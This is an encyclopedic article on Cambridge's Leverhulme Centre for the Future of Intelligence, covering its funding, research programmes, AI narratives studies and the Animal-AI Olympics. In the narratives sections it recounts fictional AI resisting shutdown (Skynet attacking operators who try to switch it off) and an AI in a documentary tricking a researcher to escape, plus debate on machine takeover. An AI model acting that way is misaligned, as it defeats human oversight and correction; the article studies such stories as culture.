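# The research programmes of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

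## The £10 million grant and how the Centre organised its research

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI, or "the Centre") is a research centre at the University of Cambridge where philosophers, computer scientists, social scientists and literary scholars study artificial intelligence and its effects on people. It opened in October 2016 with a founding grant of £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust ("the Trust"), a British charity that funds research across academic disciplines. This is the Centre's core grant, and money from any other funder for work at the Centre is an outside grant.

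The Leverhulme Trust's wealth comes from the first Viscount Leverhulme, who died in 1925 and left part of his shares in Lever Brothers, later Unilever, to pay for research and education (*Trustees' Annual Report*, 2021).

### The call and the award

In December 2014, the Leverhulme Trust announced a competition to fund whole research centres. The Trust's *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015) offered each winning centre up to £10 million over ten years. Most of the Trust's awards are far smaller, and its main type of award at the time was the research project grant, which took about a third of its yearly spending. For the new centres, the Trust asked for bold, "disruptive" thinking that combined disciplines and could change how people understand a topic important to society, and it was willing to take more risk than usual. Each university could lead only one bid.

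Because of that last rule, the first round took place inside the universities. At one of them, academics put forward ten proposals, and a panel had to pick one. A research manager there complained in Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015) that this meant comparing "apples and pears".

Cambridge prepared its bid at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which investigates threats to humanity's future such as climate change, disease, war and new technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, helped to develop it. The university's humanities research centre, CRASSH, also had a "pivotal" part in the proposal, according to Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. Cambridge announced on 3 December 2015 that the bid had succeeded. The Trust chose four centres in that first round, and the other three were for forensic science at Dundee, materials design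 at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield.

Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, became the Centre's director, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as deputy. Three partner groups at other universities, called spokes, were to do their own research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led the one at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell the one at the University of California, Berkeley. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. He said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that he expected the money to let the institute "significantly further scale up" its work.

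The founders planned to use the grant for about ten postdoctoral posts, spread over the four universities and elsewhere, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*. An executive director would start first, and most of the researchers would start from April 2017. The employment dates in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of British university research, are close to that plan. The philosopher Stephen Cave started as executive director in July 2016. Rune Nyrup joined as a postdoctoral researcher in April 2017 and Karina Vold that October. So although the Centre opened in October 2016, much of its research could not have begun until the following year.

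### What the founders promised

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in December 2015 that the Centre's core aim would be to ensure that AI develops safely and benefits people over the long term. The Centre would also cover a wider range of topics than CSER, including different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons. CSER's work on AI concentrated on catastrophe and on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

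The promise relies on a distinction, common in the field, between near-term and long-term concerns. Near-term concerns are problems that AI systems cause now or will cause soon, such as a program that turns down loan applicants because its training data reflected past prejudice. Long-term concerns are less certain problems that much more capable AI could cause. The standard example is a system that people can no longer correct or switch off.

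Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the words "at its core" for the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on extreme risks from technology, whose readers were the people most likely to welcome them. The University's press release, which followed on the same page, was more balanced and promised to explore AI's opportunities and challenges "both short and long term". But the Trust also put the long term first, and it had no such readership to please. In January 2016 it told its own readers that it had funded the Centre to build a new research field on "the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence" (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Long-term questions were therefore a large part of what the Trust believed it was funding, although neither the Trust nor the founders publicly promised them a fixed share of the money or the posts.

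Near-term and long-term concerns also overlap, and a good deal of the Centre's work was meant to address both. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example of a near-term challenge, but the Centre's description of its project on those weapons starts from a long-term concern, that military demand is a strong incentive to develop high-level AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in a 2019 paper, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, that neither research planning nor policy should treat the two separately.

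### From projects to programmes

The Centre at first organised its research into projects, each with a single line of inquiry and its own leader. When the Centre opened, Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed six projects from the new website: value alignment, kinds of intelligence, autonomous weapons, agents and persons, policy and responsible innovation, and science and value. The article gave these only as examples, so there may have been others.

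The Centre had ten projects by the time Price wrote *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an undated article for the newsletter of the European Philosophy of Science Association. He wrote it after the October 2016 launch and probably before the spring of 2020, when the terms of several project leaders ended. Most projects employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, and most spanned more than one institution or had other outside partners. Price described the projects as the "root structure" of a new community, meaning that each was supposed to produce papers and also draw researchers from its own discipline into work on AI. He picked out three subjects that were not among the six at launch: fair, trustworthy and interpretable machine learning; AI and democracy; and the stories people bring to their thinking about AI. If all six original projects were still running, these three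 bring the total to nine. The tenth was probably one of the others that the Centre later placed in its archive, *Completed Projects*.

The archive also has ten entries, but not the same ten. Two of them, *Science, Value, and the Future of Intelligence* and *Science of Intelligence and its Values*, have almost identical descriptions and look like one line of work under two titles. The table combines the lists.

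| Project | Subject | Among the six reported in October 2016 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | How to keep AI systems from acting against human values by accident | Yes | Completed |
| Kinds of intelligence | Machine, human and animal intelligence | Yes | Became a programme |
| Autonomous weapons | Prospects for regulation | Yes | Completed |
| Agents and persons | AI agency, AI personhood and what they mean for human self-understanding | Yes | Completed |
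| Policy and responsible innovation | Cooperation between developers, policymakers and others | Yes | Completed |
| Science and value | Value judgements within the science of intelligence | Yes | Completed, under two titles |
| Horizon-scanning and road-mapping | Possible AI breakthroughs and their social consequences | No | Completed |
| Politics and democracy | Political agency, accountability and representation | No | Completed |
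| Augmented intelligence; ethics of augmentation | Technology that extends human thinking | No | Completed |
| Trust and transparency | When people can understand and rely on an AI system's decisions | No | Subject continued in a programme |
| AI narratives | Fictional and non-fictional accounts of intelligent machines | No | Subject continued in a programme |

Some projects marked "No" in the third column may have begun within months of the Centre's opening, even though they are missing from the press report. David Runciman, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John all became project leaders in 2016. All three stopped being project leaders in March 2020, and around then the Centre seems to have ended much of its original structure.

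What replaced it was a smaller number of programmes, each a group of projects. In September 2025 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed five on its website:

- Kinds of Intelligence, the only launch project to survive under its own name.
- AI: Futures and Responsibility, on how to make the long-term development of AI safe and beneficial. The Centre runs it jointly with CSER.
- AI: Narratives and Justice, on the cultures that shape how people see and build AI, and what follows for diversity and social justice.
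- AI: Trust and Society, on the effects of AI systems "on society today", including fairness, accountability and democracy.
- AI: Innovation & Praxis, on tools and methods for building beneficial AI and on AI in creative work.

Another version of the list has Philosophy and Ethics of AI in place of the last of these.

In 2016 the Centre's long-term work was spread across a project on value alignment and parts of the projects on agents, weapons and policy. After the reorganisation, one of the five programmes listed by 2025 was devoted to it, and the Centre shared that programme with the institution that had drafted the original bid. Value alignment no longer had its own heading. Justice, which had not been in the title of any of the six projects reported at launch, now shared a heading with narratives. These headings are weak evidence of how much work was done on each subject, because a programme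 can have one person or fifteen.

### How to tell what the core grant paid for

The Trust's £10 million did not pay for everything that carries the Centre's name, and the rules of the scheme help to explain why. *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, published by the Oxford Law Faculty, sets out the terms for the second competition. At least 75% of a grant had to go on research staff, and the rest could cover costs such as travel, computing and technical support. The Trust would not pay for buildings or overheads, so the host university had to provide the offices. The Trust also encouraged centres to seek other funders at the same time.

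The Centre won its grant in the first round, and its terms may have been different. If the same split applied, at least £7.5 million went on researchers. That would fit the founders' plan for ten postdoctoral posts and Price's account of projects with staff attached. Most likely, the core grant paid for staff and shared costs, and the staff then raised outside grants for particular projects.

As of 2021, the core grant still made up most of the Centre's funding, according to a case study by the University of Cambridge. The University also named the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the Nuffield Foundation and the Wellcome Trust as funders. In the case study, it presented seven publications as the Centre's research. The only one it expressly linked to the core grant was a handbook chapter on AI, robotics and international security law that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with a co-author. Another,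 a report on the ethical and social implications of algorithms, received money from the Nuffield Foundation. The University named no particular grant for the other five.

A second case study, *AI narratives*, from REF 2021, lists nine grants totalling about £500,000 for the Centre's work on stories about AI. None is listed under the Trust's name. The core grant may still have contributed, since some of the researchers held posts at the Centre and their salaries would not necessarily appear in a table of project grants.

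The acknowledgements in the work itself are therefore the most reliable guide to who funded it. If a paper acknowledges the Trust's grant to the Centre, the core grant supported the work, at least in part. If it acknowledges only another funder, that funder probably paid for the project, though the core grant may have paid someone's salary. If it has no acknowledgement, an author's affiliation with the Centre shows little more than where the author worked.

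No budget, annual report by the Centre or published review by the Trust has come to light, although the second-round rules required a review partway through each grant. A budget would settle most of these questions. The Trust publishes audited accounts every year, which are the most likely source of further figures.

### The Centre in late 2026

On 21 November 2023 Cambridge brought the Centre, CSER and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI together in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Cave as its director. The Centre kept its name. *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, which the University of Cambridge published for the launch, reported that the Centre's master's course in AI ethics was in its fourth year, that the Centre had just started a second master's course, and that it hoped to add a doctoral programme.

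The Centre later lost its spoke at Oxford, the partner most closely identified with long-term risk. The Centre still named the university as a partner in a job advertisement of early 2023, but in April 2024 Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute after almost twenty years. The Decoder's article *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate, but his institute couldn't survive* attributes the closure to bureaucratic hurdles, based on a final report by Anders Sandberg, a long-time researcher at the institute. The Centre now lists spokes only at Imperial and Berkeley in *About the project*. Imperial was still active in late 2023, when Dorian Peters, one of the Centre's associate directors, spent two days a week there helping engineers to apply the Centre's ideas.

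Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, had taken over as executive director by mid-2026. Cave remains the Centre's academic director and now co-directs the Institute, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

Ten years of funding would end in December 2025 if counted from the award, or in October 2026 if counted from the Centre's opening. Neither the Trust nor the Centre appears to have announced when the core grant ends, or whether anything of similar size will follow it. A renewal looks unlikely. Under the second-round rules, the Trust would not normally award a follow-on grant, and it would be up to the university to continue a centre after its funding ended. The Trust has meanwhile been funding new centres, spending £100 million on ten in the scheme's first decade and £30 million on three more in the Trust's centenary year, according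 to Space Park Leicester's *University of Leicester receives record £10m funding to establish Leverhulme Centre*. Its next call opens in February 2027, and each university may again submit only one bid.

In 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to "build longer-lasting funding on top" of the grant. The University is still seeking such funding. On its fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, it invites philanthropists and companies to become partners and accepts donations from the public.

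## AI Narratives and Global AI Narratives

In 2017 the Centre and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, began to study the stories people tell about AI. These AI narratives include fiction, such as the Terminator films, as well as newspaper articles and advertisements. The first project, AI Narratives, covered the English-speaking West. Its successor, Global AI Narratives, ran from 2018 to 2022 and covered other parts of the world.

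### From stories to policy

Both projects are based on the claim that people who know little about AI form their expectations of it partly from films, novels and news reports, which portray it in a few recurring ways. These expectations then influence which research gets money, how governments regulate AI, and whether the public trusts it. For example, if years of films about murderous robots made patients wary of AI, a hospital might put off buying a system that would improve its diagnoses.

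The researchers did most of their testing on the narratives themselves, classifying stories, counting characters and examining pictures. They also measured what the British public expected of AI, but did not test whether stories had caused those expectations. They mostly assumed that expectations change research, regulation and trust, and supported the assumption with examples from earlier technologies.

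According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the way people talk about a new technology "can significantly influence" its development and regulation. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped to fund Global AI Narratives, made the stronger claim that public perceptions "will largely determine" how different regions develop, use and regulate AI. The Centre's claim is plausible, but the projects' own studies do not come close to establishing the Foundation's.

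### The workshops and the Royal Society report

Between May 2017 and May 2018 the partners held four workshops in Cambridge and London for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and policymakers. The first covered the most common stories about AI and their history. The second covered nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, the third how myths differ from the real technology, and the fourth how to discuss AI in public. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) summarises the workshop discussions and is not a systematic review of research.

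The researchers found that popular stories tend to give AI a human body. People think of humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings as human too. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need actors to play the machines. These humanlike machines are often exaggeratedly male or female, like the muscular Terminator or the beautiful Ava in *Ex Machina*. There are exceptions, such as the benevolent Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

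Popular stories about AI tend towards paradise or disaster, and disaster is easier to write because a story needs something to go wrong. Studios also prefer films that resemble past successes. Workshop participants also discussed "narrative injustice", meaning that women and people of colour have written few of the best-known stories about AI and seldom appear as their heroes.

The authors worried that debate about humanoid robots would distract from problems AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. They recommended a wider range of storytellers and more public discussion, but did not want anyone to control which stories people tell. But the Royal Society's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), called for more varied portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". This aim differs from helping people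 judge the technology accurately, since an accurate judgement might reduce their confidence.

Most of the evidence that stories affect policy came from the workshop on older technologies. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who headed the American atomic agency, promised nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", and people still cited the promise as an exaggeration decades later. Participants thought that such hype had affected investment, and that images of mushroom clouds had affected regulation. But Hiroshima and Chernobyl showed that radiation was dangerous, so it is hard to tell how much of the regulation was a response to stories rather than to the actual danger.

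To fill gaps in the research, the paper called for a large survey of how science fiction affects AI researchers' careers and choice of subject, and for studies comparing media coverage with public opinion and policy in different countries. Some qualitative research presented at the third workshop had already suggested that science fiction significantly influences AI researchers.

### Four hopes and four fears

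In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), project coordinators Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for immortality but fear inhumanity, meaning the loss of their identity. They hope for ease but fear obsolescence, for gratification but fear alienation from one another, and for dominance but fear an uprising. Control over the machine connects each hope with its fear.

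Stories about intelligent machines express both the hope of dominance and the fear of uprising. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) retells the Greek myth of Talos, a bronze giant who patrols the shores of Crete and throws boulders at invaders. In the Terminator films, the American military gives a similar job to Skynet, a computer system that runs its defences. To be useful in a fast war, Skynet has to recognise threats and act on them without waiting for orders. This ability also makes it dangerous, because when its operators try to switch it off, it treats them as a threat too and attacks humanity. Dihal said in a Cambridge lecture that the qualities machines would need to fulfil people's hopes also give them the autonomy not to fulfil them.

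The four pairs are useful for sorting stories, though other readers might sort the same works differently. *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", begins with a hope for ease and ends with an uprising.

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then asked the British public about all eight scenarios. Kate Coughlan worked at the BBC, and the survey used a market research panel that the firm GfK managed for the broadcaster. In all, 1,078 people completed it online, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the UK population. The 15% who had not heard of AI, or were not sure, skipped the questions about the scenarios.

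The others read a one-sentence version of each scenario, such as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us" for uprising. They rated their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and used a similar scale to rate how likely the scenario was. The table counts scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely, and scores of 1 to 3 as concerned or unlikely.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
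|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

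Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Gratification, described as a "perfect friend", worried almost three times as many people as it excited. Some of the figures partly reflect the wording. The sentence about obsolescence mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation. The authors attributed this overlap to an oversight.

The survey is weak evidence about where these expectations came from. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, which would fit with films having shaped their picture of it, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Respondents with lower incomes and less education were also less likely to have heard of the uprising scenario (39% against 47%). This surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often illustrate news about AI with the Terminator. If those respondents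 read more tabloids, and the media had a strong and simple effect, they should have been more likely to have heard of it. Showing people different stories and comparing their views afterwards would be a better test, and Cave and colleagues proposed research on how alternative stories affect people.

### Race and gender

Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, argued that English-speaking culture mostly pictures intelligent machines as White. They used ideas from critical race theory in a qualitative analysis of robots, voice assistants, stock pictures and films. They also ran two Google image searches in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their search histories would not affect the results. Among the top pictures for "artificial intelligence", two showed human hands and two showed humanoid robots, and Cave and Dihal read all four as White. Adding "robot" to the search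 made the pattern stronger.

"The Whiteness of AI" cites an experiment as evidence that people can associate a robot's white plastic with race. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues showed participants pictures of one robot in different skin tones. Between 53% and 70% of them gave the robot the race that matched its colour, although they could have answered that race did not apply.

Cave and Dihal argued that Western culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with White people, so people imagine machines with those qualities as White. They thought the simplest explanation, that mostly White designers and directors make machines in their own image, was incomplete because the same film industry has often given its aliens other races, as with Ming the Merciless in *Flash Gordon*. More speculatively, they suggested that White robot servants let people imagine a life of leisure without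 the women of colour who now do much of the domestic work.

The portrayal of aliens is good evidence that machines are not depicted as White merely by default, but it does not show which of the other explanations is right. The proposed harms are also hypotheses, including the possibility that pictures of White machines influence whom technology companies hire. Cave and Dihal called for further investigation of both the explanations and the harms.

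Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, gave a simpler explanation, arguing that the casting of robots reflects who gets work in film and has become more varied in recent series such as *Westworld*. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, wanted more attention to gender and to the different forms whiteness takes. Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* that portrayals can be varied without being diverse, because White characters and machines get a broad range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, which is beside the point because the paper is about how people picture AI.

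*Who Makes AI?* (2023), by Cave, Dihal and colleagues, is a study of AI scientists in film. Of the 1,413 high-grossing or prize-winning films it considered, 142 featured AI and 86 featured its creators, 116 in all. Nine of these creators (8%) were female, the earliest in a film from 1997. Of the 38 creators presented as geniuses, 37 were male. No woman was the sole director of any of the 142 films.

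The count includes nine corporations led by men, which are classed as male creators, and an emoji classed as female. Among the human creators, 7 of 95 (7%) are women, so the result holds.

Cave and colleagues compared their 8% with the 22% of AI professionals worldwide who are women. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the films are a century old. They measured only what is on screen and relied on other research for the effect on careers. One example was a survey in which 63% of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully of *The X-Files* their role model, though some of them would presumably have become scientists without her.

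### Global AI Narratives

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives* sets out a plan for ten workshops of one or two days, each in a different region outside the UK and North America. One took place in Tokyo on 12 September 2018, according to *Global AI Narratives (CFI, University of Cambridge)*, and Toshie Takahashi of Waseda University was the Japanese partner. The researchers also planned workshops in Singapore, Africa, South America, South Asia and China. Each workshop was to produce a report for policymakers and the media, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives*.

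The project's researchers most often contrasted Britain with Japan. The British media usually depict an intelligent machine as the Terminator, while the best-known Japanese one is Doraemon, a plump, friendly blue robot cat. Like Western stories, Japanese ones tend to give AI a body, but they more often present the machine as a friend or a tool than as a slave.

Attitudes to AI differ in the same direction as the stories about it. When British respondents disliked the idea of AI as a friend, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal noted that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about it. Stories may shape what people expect of AI, but friendly attitudes may also produce friendly stories, or both may have older causes in religion or philosophy.

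The project ended with *Imagining AI* (2023), which Cave and Dihal edited. Each of its 25 chapters deals with how one region or culture imagines intelligent machines, and together they cover material from ancient philosophy to government policy. Cave, Dihal and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon had earlier edited *AI Narratives* (2020), a history of how people have imagined such machines.

DeepMind Ethics & Society, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust funded the project, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. DeepMind's funding is a reason for some caution, because the company builds AI and has an interest in what the public thinks of it. However, Dihal also acknowledged DeepMind's funding in the papers on race and gender, which are unflattering to the industry.

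The acknowledgements also show that the core grant funded Cave, Dihal and Dillon during the first project and supported the papers on hopes and fears, public opinion, race and gender. Outside grants supplemented this funding. For the film study, they included money from the German foundation Stiftung Mercator and from a donor, Christina Gaw.

Over time the work on stories became more concerned with justice. In November 2018 Dillon was already directing a programme at the Centre called AI: Narratives and Justice. By 2020 Dihal was leading an initiative called Decolonising AI, according to the University of Cambridge. The Centre and the University of Bonn later began a series of biennial conferences with money from Stiftung Mercator. According to the Centre's *Many Worlds of AI Conference*, the first included the launch of *Imagining AI*. It also covered laws on facial recognition, discrimination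 by AI systems in the United States, and Buddhist and Indigenous approaches to technology, much of which concerns AI systems themselves more than stories about them.

### Influence on policy and the media

In its REF 2021 summary, the University credits the project with alerting policymakers and companies to the influence of stories, and names Boeing and UNESCO among the project's collaborators. It gives no example of a law, regulation or funding decision that changed as a result.

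The House of Lords offers the most promising case of the Centre's influence. In April 2018 its committee on AI complained that popular culture's picture of AI was "light-years away" from the reality. It also praised the Centre's collaboration between disciplines, in a passage that appears in the Centre's 2018 slides, *Global AI Narratives*. But the committee published seven months before the Royal Society report, which cites the committee in support. The committee therefore cannot have got the argument from that report, though it may have picked it up earlier from the Centre's researchers.

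Dihal gave another example in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*. Isaac Asimov invented his laws of robotics as a storytelling device, and they later appeared in a 100-page US Navy report. This shows that fiction reaches people who make policy, but does not establish that it changed any of their decisions.

*The Telegraph*, Sky, ITV and the BBC all covered the paper on whiteness, according to Hughes Hall's *The Whiteness of AI*. It is unclear whether picture editors now choose different images, but anyone could repeat the 2020 image searches to find out.

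### Should anyone read fiction as a forecast?

Isabella Hermann thinks that research on AI narratives takes fiction too literally. Writers give machines human bodies and wills of their own because drama needs characters, and the machines often stand for something else. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can represent organisations that blame human error because they cannot admit their own flaws. Cave and Dihal wrote in 2019 that stories about intelligent machines should broadly reflect what the technology can do. Hermann accepts this for science communication but argues that it would impoverish fiction. In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), Heffernan goes further and argues that literal readings do damage and that the idea of AI as an existential risk has its origins in fiction.

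Hermann also pointed out that the Centre had broken its own rule in *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary it made with the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion to inform viewers about machine consciousness. In the film's fictional scenes, a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out, which is the kind of portrayal the Royal Society report had warned about.

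The best reply to Hermann is that the project studied how stories affect their audiences, and the writer's intention matters little to that. A viewer who takes Skynet for a prediction will be frightened whether or not the director meant it as a metaphor. Hermann's warning about literal readings assumes that some people do read that way. Fiction can also be useful to policy without being a forecast. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) analysed almost 100 recent works alongside interviews with technologists and writers to identify themes for the near future of AI.

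This reply does not supply the missing evidence on policy. The scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also named science fiction, above all the Terminator, as the main influence on public perceptions, but the project already had plenty of expert opinion.

### Stories of machine takeover

The researchers wanted to explain why people tell stories of machine takeover, and spent much less effort on whether it could happen. The Royal Society's 2018 report said that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all. It warned that false fears could lead governments to over-regulate or to spend time on unnecessary rules. Cave was also sceptical, arguing in *Always on my mind*, in Cambridge Alumni Magazine, that intelligence does not increase along a single line and that people project agency onto their tools.

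They traced the fear to colonialism. Colonisers had justified their rule by claiming to be more intelligent than the people they conquered, so their descendants might well fear meeting something more intelligent than themselves. Cave and Dihal added that this is why the machines that take over in films are usually White, because a White audience imagines that only a superior version of itself could defeat it.

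This may be right about the films, but it has no bearing on whether people could lose control of a very capable AI system, because a fear with a discreditable history can still be justified. The estimate of decades or centuries also looks much less reliable than it did in 2018, because AI has advanced so quickly since then.

The Royal Society report includes an argument for frightening stories. Some participants in the workshop on nuclear power thought that public fear had helped make safety part of the industry's culture. The report accepts that extreme fear can have this benefit, because it can lead researchers and regulators to consider safety early.

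## Kinds of Intelligence and the philosophy of AI

Researchers in the Kinds of Intelligence programme compare the minds of animals, people and machines. Engineers have usually measured machine intelligence against human performance. In the Turing test, for example, a machine passes if people mistake its written answers for a person's. Such a test cannot measure an octopus's intelligence, and it may miss much of what a computer can do. The programme instead aimed to map "the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or hybrid, according to the Centre's *Kinds of intelligence*. The Centre expected this map to improve predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and assessments of its benefits and risks.

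Marta Halina directed the programme in its early years. The University of Cambridge Department of History and Philosophy of Science lists the Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation as the programme's funders. The foundation supported Halina's project on creative intelligence, which asked whether machines or animals can be creative. She planned to describe creativity along several dimensions, without using human creativity as the standard. Another project, the Atlas of Intelligences, collects research on all kinds of minds, "from humans to hagfish, bacteria to bee colonies".

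### The Animal-AI Olympics

Psychologists test what a crow knows by hiding food and watching what the crow does. In 2019 the Centre's researchers turned such experiments into a competition for AI systems, the Animal-AI Olympics. Announcing the competition, Crosby and Beyret wrote that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and that "it is now time to tackle the easy ones". Computers had by then beaten the best human players at chess and Go, but they were worse than many animals at finding food behind a wall.

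*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the simulated arena, a fenced square 40 units on each side. The AI system controls a ball one unit wide, called the agent. At each step the agent receives an image from a single camera and its own speed. It can then move forwards or backwards and turn six degrees to either side. It can push objects but cannot pick them up. Experimenters add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to the arena.

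Coloured balls represent food. A green ball adds points and ends the test, a yellow ball adds points and usually lets the test continue, and a red ball takes points away and ends the test. The agent also loses 1/T points at every step, where T is the number of steps allowed, so it loses one point if it uses them all. It passes if its final score is above a threshold. The organisers generally set the threshold so that an agent had to collect all the food it could reach in the time.

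The organisers kept the tests secret so that entrants could not train agents on those tests and little else. A small experiment by Beyret and colleagues illustrates the problem with such narrow training. An agent trained on mazes laid out on a two-by-two grid solved 99% of mazes of that type, but only 78% of three-by-three mazes and 41% of circular ones.

Entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics received the arena and its objects, and could build any training exercises they liked. When they submitted an agent, they learned only how many tests it had passed. Sixty teams worked on the problem for four months, according to *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020). The 900 tests consisted of 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions. The core grant supported the work, and the AI company GoodAI was an outside supporter, according to its *Animal-AI Olympics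 results* (2020).

### Passing a test without the ability

Some of the tests were about object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden thing still exists. Even chicks a few days old seem to have it. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the agent cannot move while a green ball drops out of sight behind a wall. The agent then has to go and get the ball.

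An agent could do this without keeping any record of the ball. If food was often behind walls during training, the agent might have learned to go around the nearest wall whenever it sees no food, which would lead it to the ball.

Psychologists guard against this by changing the set-up. For example, they may give a chick two screens, one too small to hide the object. A chick that knows where the object went should look behind the large screen, but an animal or machine that tries the nearest screen will often choose wrongly.

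The organisers also wrote a simple program for comparison. It adds up the colours in the left and right halves of the picture, then steers towards food and away from danger. The table gives the percentage of tests passed by this program, by the best entrant in each category, and on average by the entrants that had higher total scores than the program.

| Type of test | Simple program | Best entrant | Average entrant |
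|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 56.7 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| Choosing a branch of a Y-shaped maze | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Going round a barrier | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Maze with several arms | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
| Working out where food must be | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Waiting for a larger reward | 32.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
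| Comparing quantities | 41.1 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Unfamiliar colours and situations | 26.7 | 54.4 | 35.0 |
| Moving with the lights off | 28.9 | 57.8 | 40.5 |

The simple program failed every test of object permanence, so following colours was not enough to pass them. It cannot count, but it passed 41.1% of the tests on quantities, slightly more than the average entrant. It did so well probably because a larger pile of food fills more of the picture with the right colour. Passing one of those tests is therefore poor evidence of a sense of number.

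Failures can also mislead, because an agent may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The average entrant did worse than the simple program on the gravity tests. When Crosby and colleagues watched the agents, they saw that many failed because they did not recognise food in the upper half of their view, presumably as a result of training with food on the ground.

It is reasonable to doubt whether tests made for animals measure anything in machines. A psychologist can assume that a hungry rat wants food, can see it and can walk to it, but these assumptions may not hold for a new program. *CheeseBench* (2026), a set of rodent experiments adapted for language models, also criticises the Animal-AI tasks for not closely reproducing the original rodent procedures. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) supports using animal methods on AI if researchers rule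 out other explanations and account for each system's constraints.

This doubt is a good reason to distrust any single score, but it is a weaker objection to a large set of tests, because a trick that works on one task will usually fail on a related one. Beyret and colleagues gave this as a reason for testing each agent on so many tasks.

### Children and later AI systems

Beyret and colleagues put human performance at close to 100%. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues checked this in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) by giving 40 of the tasks to children aged 6 to 10 as an online game. The children watched a two-minute video, played some practice rounds and had twice as much time as the AI agents. The researchers excluded participants that did badly on the easiest tasks, leaving 52 children and 30 agents.

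The children won 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. The best agent, ironbar, won 49%. Children and agents did about equally well at fetching food in the open and choosing between rewards, but the children did far better on tasks with barriers and hidden objects. Both groups did poorly at using tools.

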